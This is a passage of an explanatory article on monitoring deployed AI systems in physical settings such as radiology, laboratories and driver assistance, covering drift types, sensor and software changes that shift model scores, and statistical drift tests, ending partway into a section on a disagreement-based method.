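# Monitoring AI systems in physical settings after deployment: inputs, decisions, outcomes and human overrides

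## What is monitored once an AI system is in use?

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system after people have begun to use it for real work. Engineers have monitored software for crashes and slow responses for decades, but these checks do not catch every failure of an AI system, which can keep returning answers at the usual speed and in the usual format while more of them are wrong. Such errors matter a great deal in physical settings, where the inputs come from sensors (a scanner, a camera, a thermometer) and the answers lead to a treatment, a braking manoeuvre or a change in a valve setting. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system rather than the manufacturer that built it, needs other evidence that the answers are still reliable.

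### From the physical quantity to the outcome

When a hospital CT scanner sends X-rays through a patient's body, the tissue absorbs some of them, and every later step depends on how much it absorbs. Detectors convert the remaining radiation into electrical readings, which the scanner's software uses to compute an image. A model gives the image a score, such as 0.83 for a possible tumour, and the system compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the scan. A radiologist accepts or rejects that decision. The patient then goes for a biopsy or goes home, and some weeks later a diagnosis establishes whether the decision was right. A driverless car follows a similar sequence, but an actuator (a motor that works the brakes or the steering) takes the radiologist's place, and the whole sequence takes a fraction of a second.

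A fault at any point on this chain can affect everything after it. Teams take measurements at four places.

| Signal | What the team measures | When it arrives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input signal | Sensor readings and their distribution, missing values, device and software versions | With each case, before the decision | Little, since the data pass through the system anyway; someone has to keep the device records |
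| Decision signal | Flag rates, scores, confidence, refusals, requests for help | At the moment of the decision | Little; a log is enough |
| Override | A person rejects, reverses or replaces a decision | Seconds to days later, when someone reviews the decision | Little if the software records it during normal work |
| Outcome signal | What was true or what happened afterwards: a confirmed diagnosis, a traffic violation | At once for a collision, months later for some diagnoses | Often a lot: follow-up tests, expert time, searches through records |

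Input and decision signals are easy to collect, but neither shows whether the system's decisions are correct. A new scanner may change every image without making any decision wrong. Changes in decisions are more closely related to harm, but they are still ambiguous. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of ways to detect degradation, describes the basic method, which is to compare the distribution of the model's recent outputs with that of an earlier period and raise an alarm when the distance between them passes a threshold. But if a tool starts to miss ten tumours a week and also starts to flag ten healthy patients a week, its flag rate does not change.

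When the number of alerts changes, the count alone may not show why. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses had reported too many of them. The model is a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two explanations. The new disease may have changed the mix of patients and made the model less accurate. Or the alerts may have been accurate but still a burden, because the wards had so many very sick people. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in that first wave went to intensive care or died.

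A person who overrides a model often has information that the model lacks. For example, a radiologist can look up last year's scan, and a safety driver can look out of the window. But people make mistakes too, so overrides don't reveal errors that the person also makes or lets through, and some overrides replace a correct decision with a wrong one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, therefore has senior clinicians review clusters of overrides together with alert rates, near-miss reports and records of software updates. They do this weekly or monthly, and again after an incident or an update, partly to tell random variation from drift.

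Only outcome signals measure correctness directly, because they compare each decision with a label, the confirmed truth for that case. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that labels are often late, expensive or missing after release. That is why the other signals are monitored too.

### Three forms of drift

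Drift is a change over time in the inputs (X), or in the relation between the inputs and the truth (Y). P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, P(Y) is the frequency of the condition, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the condition given a particular input. The standard classification groups drift by which of these change and which stay fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), does not. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used in a clinic on younger ones. The patients differ, but the rules of diagnosis are the same. The risk is that the model now receives inputs that were rare in its training data.

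In label shift, the frequency of the disease, P(Y), changes, while the appearance of sick and healthy people, P(X|Y), stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the example of flu in winter. The effect on a risk score can be large. Guan and colleagues imagine a sepsis model developed at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used at one where 20% do. The odds of sepsis before examination rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' rule the odds for a patient with any given findings rise by the same factor. Findings that meant a 30% risk at the first hospital mean a risk of about 49% at the second, but the model still gives 30%.

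In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), changes while the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays the same. For example, after a factory changes the lubricant in its pumps, a vibration level that used to mean months of remaining life might come days before a breakdown. A new clinical guideline can have the same effect if it changes the diagnosis for patients with identical test results. Monitoring inputs alone cannot detect pure concept drift, because the inputs look the same as before.

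Real changes usually combine more than one type. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury for nine years. Both the frequency of the injury and its relation to the predictors changed, which worsened the models' probability calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The models kept their ability to rank patients by risk, so a team that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

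Drift does not always harm performance, so it helps to test for drift and harm separately. Dolin and colleagues propose one test of whether the distribution has changed since before release, and another of whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance τ that the team sets beforehand (M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is, say, the accuracy before release and M₁ the accuracy now). With τ at two percentage points, a fall from 90% to 89% is acceptable, but a fall from 90% to 87% is a harmful shift. A team can run the first test on inputs alone but needs labels for the second.

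Some failures happen without drift. A single unreadable image or absurd laboratory value can lead to a confident wrong answer even when the overall distribution of inputs looks normal. Guan and colleagues call this a "hard failure", to distinguish it from the slow decline they call "soft failure". Monitoring that only compares distributions will tend to miss hard failures.

### False alarms and detection delay

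All these figures vary from day to day even when nothing is wrong, so the team has to set a limit beyond which it investigates. A lower limit shortens the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm, but it also gives people more false alarms to investigate.

Raising an alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays the detection of faults. Suppose that a daily figure follows a normal distribution, that the days are independent, and that a fault raises the mean by 1.5 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures the ordinary day-to-day scatter). If the limit is 2.33 standard deviations above the healthy mean, a healthy system crosses it on 1 day in 100. After the fault, the limit is only 0.83 standard deviations above the new mean, so the figure crosses it on about 1 day in 5 and the average wait for an alarm is about five days. Raising the limit to 3.09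 standard deviations above the healthy mean reduces false alarms to 1 day in 1,000 but increases the average wait to about 18 days.

A team also watches more than one figure. With twenty, each at the lower limit, it should expect a false alarm roughly every five days, and staff who have chased several of those may well stop looking. More cases per day help with both false alarms and detection delay, because the scatter of a rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. A rate from 100 cases scatters ten times as much as one from 10,000, so small groups of patients and single devices are harder to monitor. Dolin and colleagues describe a trade-off among control of false alarms, detection delay, the budget for labels and the fineness of the subgroups, and they want teams to state which they have put first. A team can reasonably start by estimating the harm from delay, which is the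 number of extra errors per day times the days until the alarm, weighted by how badly each error affects someone.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Much of this monitoring is needed because even a thorough test before release cannot cover changes that happen afterwards. Guan and colleagues report on a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland hospitals, in which researchers tracked for two and a half years how well four models predicted death in hospital. The models could stay effective for more than a year, but their performance gradually declined. Ten-fold cross-validation, a routine check in which developers split their historical data into ten parts and test on each in turn, gave limited guidance on how well the models would last, because shuffled records from one period contain no information about the next. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* lists model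 updates, new scanners, a different frequency of disease and altered workflows as changes that can affect performance after a regulator has authorised a product.

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as AI 800-4. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees (elsewhere it gives a total of over 250). It argues more broadly that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use, and that a system may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. The first point applies to any deployed system, but the second mainly concerns generative AI, the report's main subject, and has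 less force for a model that always returns the same score for the same image.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: how do people and the system interact, and is the output clear and of high quality?
- security: is the system safe from attack and misuse?
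- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and standards?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Input, decision and outcome signals fall mostly under functionality, and overrides under human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues say may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

Their central finding is that trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods do not yet exist. One attendee remarked, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Under the theme of functionality, attendees said more specifically that they lacked good reference data to check against and agreed baselines or thresholds for action, and that they had trouble detecting drift at all. These findings come from notes that two reviewers sorted by theme. They show what practitioners say they lack,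 but do not measure how often monitoring fails.

Only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, include a plan for surveillance after release, according to Dolin and colleagues, who took the figure from a review by Muralidharan and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* repeats the figure and credits Dolin and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes what appears to be the same review, which used public summaries of the evidence for 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. The 9% therefore covers devices only up to 2023, and it probably reflects what the summaries mention, which may be less than what manufacturers do. By 5 December 2025 the list had nearly doubled to 1,357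 devices, the total given in the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 16.7% of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024 reported a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan sets out in advance how the manufacturer may modify the model, but does not necessarily commit the manufacturer to monitoring it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of the hospitals that monitored their AI had no continuous detection of drift.

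### The running example

One hospital will serve as the example from here on. It does not exist, and all of its numbers are invented.

The hospital uses a tool that reads 1,000 chest scans a day and flags those that may show lung cancer. Scanner B produces 50 of the scans, and other machines produce the rest. The tool flags 5% of all scans, or 50 a day. Radiologists look at every scan after the tool has made its decision, and they override 3% of the decisions, or 30 a day. The tool is wrong on 4% of scans, or 40 a day, counting cancers it misses and healthy patients it flags. The hospital confirms diagnoses only after 30 days, so nobody can know the error rate on the day itself. Radiologists miss some of the tool's errors and override some of its correct decisions, so the overrides and errors only partly overlap. At first, all these rates are the same on every scanner.

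Then a technician installs a software update on scanner B. The scanner restarts normally, the tool accepts its images, and no error message appears.

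## How do sensor and calibration changes reach the model?

The update on scanner B may have changed every image it produces, even with no change in the patients. The tool receives only the numbers that the scanner computes, so a difference in those numbers affects its score in the same way whether it comes from a lung or from the scanner's software. A sensor can keep working after it loses its calibration, the match between its reading and the true physical quantity.

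### How a reading changes while the world does not

For many sensors a straight line is a good enough description:

reading = a + b × true value + noise

A sensor's reading can be written as a + b × the true value + noise. A perfect sensor has a = 0, b = 1 and no noise. An offset is a value of a other than 0. If only a changes, to 2, a thermometer reads two degrees too high at every temperature. A gain error is a value of b other than 1. If only b changes, to 1.05, the thermometer reads one degree too high at 20 degrees and five degrees too high at 100. Noise scatters the readings around the right value, and because its average is zero, checking the average reading will not detect it.

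| Cause | Usual effect on the reading | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing of a detector or lamp | Gain falls or the offset creeps, and noise often grows | Months or years |
| Dirt or scratches on a lens | Lower contrast, parts of the scene missing | Minutes for mud, months for scratches |
| A knock or heat that moves a sensor | Objects appear in the wrong place | Sudden, or with the temperature |
| A replaced part | A new offset, gain and noise pattern | At once |
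| New firmware or image-processing software | Different sharpness, contrast or brightness | At once, often on one device at a time |
| A new reagent lot in a laboratory | A new offset or gain for one test | At once |

Misalignment matters most where a system combines sensors. Many driverless cars pair a camera with a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. To match a laser point to a pixel, the software needs the exact angle between the two sensors. If that angle is off by 1.25 degrees, a point 50 metres away is placed about 1.1 metres from its true position. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) presents a detector for such errors and lists sensor drift, temperature changes and faulty recalibration as causes.

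Image-processing software, unlike the other causes, is meant to alter the image. In a mammography machine, which takes X-ray images of the breast, it may reduce noise, enhance edges and adjust the contrast to suit the human eye. According to Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, AI companies design their products for these processed images, largely because hospitals rarely keep the raw data for long. One manufacturer's updates have changed the brightness of implants and the look of the skin line, and one update raised the X-ray dose for small breasts. Suppliers' notes on such changes are sometimes incomplete.

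A laboratory analyser measures a substance in blood through its reaction with a chemical, called a reagent, which manufacturers make in lots that differ slightly. Suppose a new lot makes readings of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, 4% too high. A patient with a true value of 102 now gets a result of 106, and a model set to warn at 105 issues a warning. Laboratories guard against this by tying their results to a common reference through a documented chain of calibrations, each of which adds some uncertainty. For some substances no such reference exists, and laboratories can only improve the agreement between methods. Li and Plebani (2026) point out in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* that a model trained on one analyser may therefore do worse on another, even when the test name and unit are the same.

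These faults do not fit neatly into the three forms of drift. The bad reagent lot changes P(X), as covariate shift does, but it also changes P(Y|X), because a result of 106 now comes from patients whose true value is 102 and so indicates a smaller risk than before. Unlike pure concept drift, this change can be detected in the inputs.

### From a small offset to many more flags

Suppose the tool's scores, suitably rescaled, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hospital has set the threshold at 1.645 to flag the top 5% of scans. If the update makes scanner B's images a little sharper, and this raises every score from that scanner by 0.5, the threshold is then only 1.145 standard deviations above the scanner's new mean. Since 12.6% of a normal distribution lies above that point, scanner B goes from 2.5 flags a day to 6.3.

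The increase is this large because the threshold sits in the tail of the distribution, where few scores lie above it and many lie just below. The same shift would raise a 50% flag rate to 69%, a factor of 1.4, but a 1% flag rate to 3.4%, a factor of 3.4. Systems that look for rare conditions usually have thresholds in the tail, so a small offset can change their flag rate by a large factor.

A downward offset is harder to notice. If the scores fell by 0.5 instead, the flag rate on scanner B would drop to 1.6%, less than one flag a day, and people rarely complain about getting too few alerts. But if scans that contain a tumour have an average score of 2.5, with the same scatter, the tool would flag 80% of them before the change and only 64% after it. Noise can also change the flag rate without moving the average. If it widens the distribution of scores by 20%, the flag rate rises from 5% to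 8.5%.

How much a change in the image affects the score depends on the model and can't reliably be judged by how large the change looks to a person. The score may barely change when an image brightens enough for every radiologist to notice, yet shift substantially with a change in sharpness that hardly anyone would see.

### Mammography machines and their software

Researchers in Aberdeen documented a case of this kind in 2023. They ran Mia, a commercial program that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, on 55,916 screening exams that a Scottish service had carried out between April 2016 and March 2019. The study was retrospective, so the program's output affected no patient. All five mammography machines were the same make and model, on which nobody had evaluated the program before. At the threshold the vendor had fixed in advance, the program would have recalled 47.7% of the women for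 further tests, compared with the 5.0% that the service had recalled.

The vendor then derived a new threshold from 16,204 of the service's own screens. With this threshold in place, the researchers saw the program's recall rate jump on four of the machines, on a different date for each. The image headers (the technical data stored in each image file) gave the explanation, since each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Under the old version the monthly recall rate lay between 8.3% and 13.2%, and under the new one between 23.8% and 38.6%, roughly a threefold increase. In the normal model above, a rise from 10% to 30% takes a shift of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The first human reader recalled between 3.8% and 6.9% of women a month before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it. Mackenzie and colleagues describe the change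 in sharpness as hardly visible to the eye. (They put the increase at about fourfold and connect it with a later version, 1.10; the figures given here are the Aberdeen team's own.)

The staggered dates make this strong evidence, because a change in the women who came for screening is very unlikely to have coincided with each machine's upgrade. The program itself did not change. With a separate threshold for each software version (0.27 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), the recall rate fell to 13.0%. The program would then have caught 91.4% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 86.1% for the first reader. However, the study covered only one program in one service, and the vendor calculated the thresholds.

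A new threshold does not always fix the problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine in a Swiss screening programme. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. With the same threshold of 23 for all three makes, the program flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images but 5.0% of the Philips images. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips machines, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE.

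Blum and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each make of machine, which cut the overall share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%. The program still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on the Philips machines. If it had simply scored all Philips images too low, a lower threshold would have fixed the problem, so it probably separates cancers from healthy tissue less well on these images. An executive of the vendor said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. There were few cancers, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same data, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data. A screening site that replaced its Siemens machine with a Philips one would be affected by this difference immediately.

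Google's mammography system also needed a new threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on 115,973 older British mammograms, where it recalled 10.9% of the women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. In 2023 they ran it at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. After about two weeks it was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system still ranked cases as well as before, with a 0.98 chance that a breast with cancer scored higher than one without. The original threshold came from images taken in 2016, seven years earlier. Kelly and colleagues found that the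 human readers' results had shifted too, so new machines are only one possible explanation.

Such differences between machines are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected header data from 498 British mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%. One physics department's records of 26 Hologic machines over 14 years show between two and six software versions in use at any one time. One version lasted ten years, others only one or two. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI, but developers may have little data for a given version. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* breaks down a collection of about 40,000 mammography studies by software version. One version accounts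 for 45.8% of the studies, while version 1.8 of the Selenia Dimensions software, the one behind the jump in Scotland, accounts for 2.5%.

### A vehicle camera that still delivers images

A scratch on a vehicle's camera lens lowers the rate at which the perception software detects pedestrians. The software then tends to detect each pedestrian later, which leaves less time to brake, but nothing fails outright. Borth, Tiemann and Barbini add in *Meets Expectations* that the weather can hide the fault. If scratches build up while the changing season improves visibility, the detection rate looks normal.

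Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD (Full Self-Driving), requires an attentive driver and relies on cameras alone. It includes software that should recognise degraded visibility and warn the driver. In March 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) stepped up an investigation of 3.2 million vehicles over concerns that this software had not detected glare, dust and other airborne obstructions, or had warned the driver only immediately before a crash (Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes*, 2026). NHTSA linked nine incidents to the problem, one of them fatal, and was looking into six more. Tesla's own analysis indicated that an updated version of the software might have affected three of the incidents.

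The investigation does not establish a defect, and NHTSA was still requesting data from Tesla in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Crashes may also have been under-reported because of limitations in Tesla's data and labelling, according to the regulator's view quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Glare is a change in the world rather than a camera fault, but the monitoring software has the same difficulty with both, because it has to infer from the images alone that they have lost information.

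### Reference objects of known value

The most direct way to check a sensor is to measure something whose true value is known. Laboratories run control samples of known concentration, and hospital physicists image a phantom, a test block with structures that imitate tissue. A check at a single value can miss errors that cancel there. For example, a sensor with an offset of 5 and a gain of 0.95 reads 100 when the true value is 100, but 24 when the true value is 20. Checking at two known values reveals both errors if the sensor's response is linear, and repeated measurements of the same object reveal the noise.

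Phantoms can reveal a change in image processing. In the British audit, two images of the same phantom, taken five months apart on the same Fujifilm machine, differed visibly in contrast after a software change. But Mackenzie and colleagues caution that image processing adapts to its subject and may treat real breast tissue differently from a plastic phantom. An acceptable phantom image therefore does not establish that the model's scores are unchanged. The physics department in the audit typically tests each machine every six months, so a fault that begins just after one test can last almost six months before the next.

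### Comparison of redundant sensors

When two sensors measure the same quantity, a team can continuously monitor the difference between them without a reference object. A disagreement shows that at least one sensor is wrong. If there is a third sensor, the one that disagrees with the other two is probably wrong.

The size of the mismatch between two sensors can be a poor measure of the danger. *FlowCalib* (2026) reports a test in which either the lidar or the camera pointed in the wrong direction, with the same mismatch in each case. Object detection suffered mainly when the lidar was misaligned and hardly at all when the camera was, since current systems use the lidar as their reference and the camera as a supplement. An alarm based only on the mismatch could not distinguish the two faults.

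This check cannot detect a fault that all the sensors share. If three thermometers read three degrees too high because a technician calibrated them against the same faulty reference, the differences between their readings stay at zero. Two cameras that face the same low sun, or run the same defective firmware, can also fail together. Sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar, share fewer faults.

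Borth and colleagues also compare a sensor's output at different moments. If a camera system detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, the team can check the recording to see whether the system should already have detected the same person at 20 metres, given the weather. If late detections happen too often, something is wrong with the lens, the electronics or the model. The method needs no outside record of who was on the road, but it can't count pedestrians the system never detected.

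### A fixed test set, replayed after each change

A team can store a few hundred inputs with known answers and run them through the system after every change. If the model always returns the same score for the same image, even a tiny difference from the old scores shows that something relevant has changed. This works well for changes to the model itself, which are frequent. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that commercial mammography programs receive regular updates. The test also catches altered thresholds and errors in the code that prepares the images.

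But the replay starts from stored files, so it misses any fault that arises before the files are saved. At the example hospital, a replay after the update to scanner B would reproduce the old scores exactly, and the team might conclude that nothing was wrong. To test the update, the team would need raw detector data from before the change, which it could process with both the old and new software before scoring both versions. Hospitals often lack such data. The British breast-screening programme does not routinely keep unprocessed images because of storage costs, according to *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*.

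### Paired measurements before and after maintenance

In a paired comparison, the team measures the same objects before and after a change. For example, a laboratory that receives a new reagent lot can run the same blood samples with both lots. Differences between patients then cancel out, so the team needs fewer samples to detect a shift. If the change raises scores by 0.5 and the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average difference across ten pairs is 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. The shift is more than five times as large. If the team compared two separate groups of ten patients instead, and scores varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error would be about 0.45 and the shift would be barely distinguishable from chance.

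Patients should not receive a second dose of X-rays just to test a scanner, so hospitals have to use phantoms, which have the weakness already described, or reprocess raw data. A paired comparison also tests whether the readings agree, not whether they are correct. If the scanner had been drifting for a year before maintenance, a perfect match between the readings before and after would mean the error was still there. The average difference can be zero even when a gain error raises high values and lowers low ones, so the team should plot the differences against the size of the reading.

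Skipping the comparison is risky even when the maintenance was meant to correct the sensor. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tested an automatic method for correcting the angle between camera and lidar on recordings from a public driving dataset. When the initial error was 1.25 degrees, the method increased it to 6.24 or 8.14 degrees, depending on which laser points it used. An error of 6.24 degrees shifts a point 50 metres away by about 5.5 metres. When the initial error was 7.52 degrees, the method either made no clear difference or made the error worse.

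### A log of devices, versions and maintenance

A log lets a team trace a change in decisions to its cause, although it doesn't detect the change itself. The Aberdeen researchers could explain the jump in recalls because every image header included the software version. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (Sconfienza, 2026) proposes a minimum record for each scan that includes the machine's vendor and model, the scanning protocol's name and version, the reconstruction method, the dose and the AI tool's version. In a laboratory, the equivalent record would include the analyser, the measurement procedure, the reagent lot and the calibration status. A deployer should also store the dates of the last calibration and the last repair with each decision, since entries in a technician's paper notebook are hard to match to thousands of scores.

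In the running example, the update adds about four flags to the hospital's usual 50 a day. The daily count normally varies by about seven in either direction, so anyone watching only the total is unlikely to notice the increase soon. If the log records the scanner and its software version, the team can count scanner B's flags before and after the update and see that they rose from 2.5 a day to 6.3.

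The version number describes the machine only partly. Mackenzie and colleagues found up to five different combinations of processing settings within one group of Hologic software versions, and some of the settings appear in the headers as long strings of letters and numbers with no key. Headers can also be incomplete or wrong, and Sconfienza notes that scans imported from other hospitals are especially likely to lack data. The log is least useful for faults that develop gradually, such as a detector losing a little sensitivity every month, because they don't produce a dated entry as a technician's visit does.

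## What can inputs and decisions show before outcomes are known?

A team has to compare recent data with older data to find a gradual fault that no log records. For the first 30 days, the team at the example hospital has no diagnoses, so it can compare only the images, scores, flags and radiologists' overrides.

### How to compare two sets of inputs

A comparison needs a recent set of data and a reference set, usually from a period when the system worked well. Two samples from the same source will differ by chance, so every test compares the observed difference with what chance alone would produce.

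The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (KS test) handles one numerical feature at a time, such as the sharpness of each image. For any value x, let F₀(x) be the share of reference images with a sharpness of x or less, and F₁(x) the same share among recent images. The test takes the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|, over all x

Suppose sharpness follows a normal distribution and the update on scanner B raises it by half a standard deviation. The gap is widest halfway between the old and new means, where F₀ is 60% and F₁ is 40%, so D is about 0.20. With a large reference set, chance alone produces a gap above 1.36/√m in 5% of tests, where m is the number of recent scans. For one day's 50 scans, that limit is 0.19, so the test has a reasonable chance of catching the change on the first day. For a week's 350 scans, the limit falls to 0.07, and an alarm is almost certain.

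The population stability index (PSI) works on categories, or on a numerical feature that someone has first cut into bins. It compares the share of cases in each category j, pⱼ in the reference set and qⱼ in the recent one:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

A category adds to the PSI whether its share grows or shrinks, and identical shares give zero. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a significant change that calls for action. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, calls the index the dominant tool in industry but points out that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the risk of error depends on the number of categories and cases.

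Scanner B illustrates the problem. Its share of flagged scans rises from 5% to 12.6%, which gives a PSI of 0.077 for the two categories "flagged" and "not flagged". By custom that is little change, no matter how many scans the team collects. Ba builds on a better rule from Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that without drift the quantity PSI × nm/(n + m) follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the sizes of the two samples and r is the number of categories. If the reference set is very large, the factor is simply m. For two categories, chance exceeds 3.84 in 5% of tests. One day on scanner B gives 50 × 0.077, or about 3.8, and a week gives about 27. (The shortcut is only safe with a large reference set. With five categories and two samples of equal size, it raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31.5%.)

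Testing features one by one can miss a change in how they combine. The third method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares whole cases. For images, a team first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise it. A function called a kernel then scores the similarity of two embeddings, for instance from 1 for identical ones down towards 0 for very different ones:

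MMD² = average similarity(old, old) + average similarity(new, new) − 2 × average similarity(old, new)

If the average similarity is 0.60 between two old images, 0.60 between two new images, and 0.55 between an old and a new image, then MMD² is 0.10. If the update had changed nothing, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero. To find the alarm limit, the team shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates MMD² each time.

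Dolin and colleagues recommend MMD for data with many dimensions but warn that its results depend on the kernel, the function that measures how similar two inputs are. If similarity falls too quickly with distance, every pair of images looks unrelated, and if it falls too slowly, every pair looks alike. MMD also needs more cases to reach the same sensitivity as the number of dimensions grows.

### False alarms from many tests

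A team that tests twenty independent features every day at the 5% level should expect one false alarm a day on average, and at least one on 64% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here giving 0.25% per feature, which reduces the share of days with a false alarm to about 5%. However, each feature then has to change more before its test detects the change.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ba recommends for monitoring many features, is less strict than Bonferroni when several features change together. It ranks the features, starting with the change least likely to be due to chance, and loosens the limit down the list. On average, false alarms make up at most a chosen share of the flagged features. This makes it easier to catch a scanner fault that alters ten features at once.

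Small samples can cause drift alarms even when nothing has drifted. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public income dataset with 14 features and no drift, using ten bins per feature and a PSI limit of 0.2. Averaged over five runs, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, on about 12 with 150 and on 1.6 with 200. Chance explains the result at 50 cases, since ten bins give an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18, without any drift. At 100 cases, chance explains only about seven alarm days. Nearly empty bins, which make the logarithm in the index very large, may account for the rest.

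Singh's other results need more caution. Fourteen separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests at the 5% significance level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days, but Singh reports false alarms on less than one day in 30. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show the same counts with and without it.

A larger window of recent cases makes detection more reliable but slower. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which used satellite images, detection rates generally rose with window size, but larger windows took longer to fill and process. Sequential methods instead update the evidence after every case. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), a monitor in effect bets that the data have changed and revises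 its estimate of the kind of change as cases arrive. The method controls the average time to a false alarm, at least when the reference set is large. At the same false-alarm level, such monitors detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed estimate on three real datasets, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Even a correct drift alarm is weak evidence about errors. The tool might misread one kind of scan, which makes up 4% of the total, and read all others correctly. If all the other scans became brighter and the tool still read them correctly, an input test would detect a large shift and raise an alarm, but the error rate would stay at 4%. If the misread kind instead grew to 6% of scans, the error rate would rise to 6%, but a KS test on any one feature would have a gap of at most 0.02 to detect. With 1,000 scans a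 day, the measured gap must exceed 0.043 to be significant at the 5% level.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, proves that the loss of accuracy after a shift depends only on how many cases move into the region where the model makes mistakes, and that no statistic without labels can locate that region. In its experiments, a shift detector raised no alarm on harmless shifts only 50% of the time on average. Requiring that the model's confidence also drop before raising an alarm increased this to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%.

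The second condition assumes that confidence tracks accuracy. That assumption failed on a bank-marketing dataset, where confidence fell sharply although the shift was harmless. The detector avoided a false alarm only 23% of the time, with or without the extra check. With an overconfident model, the check would instead suppress true alarms.

### D3M: disagreement as a substitute for labels

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents another method with the same goal. This three-step method, called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), uses growing disagreement among models as a warning of errors. Many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar cases, because the training data leave little room for disagreement there. On unfamiliar cases they may disagree,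 and when they do, at least some of them must be wrong.

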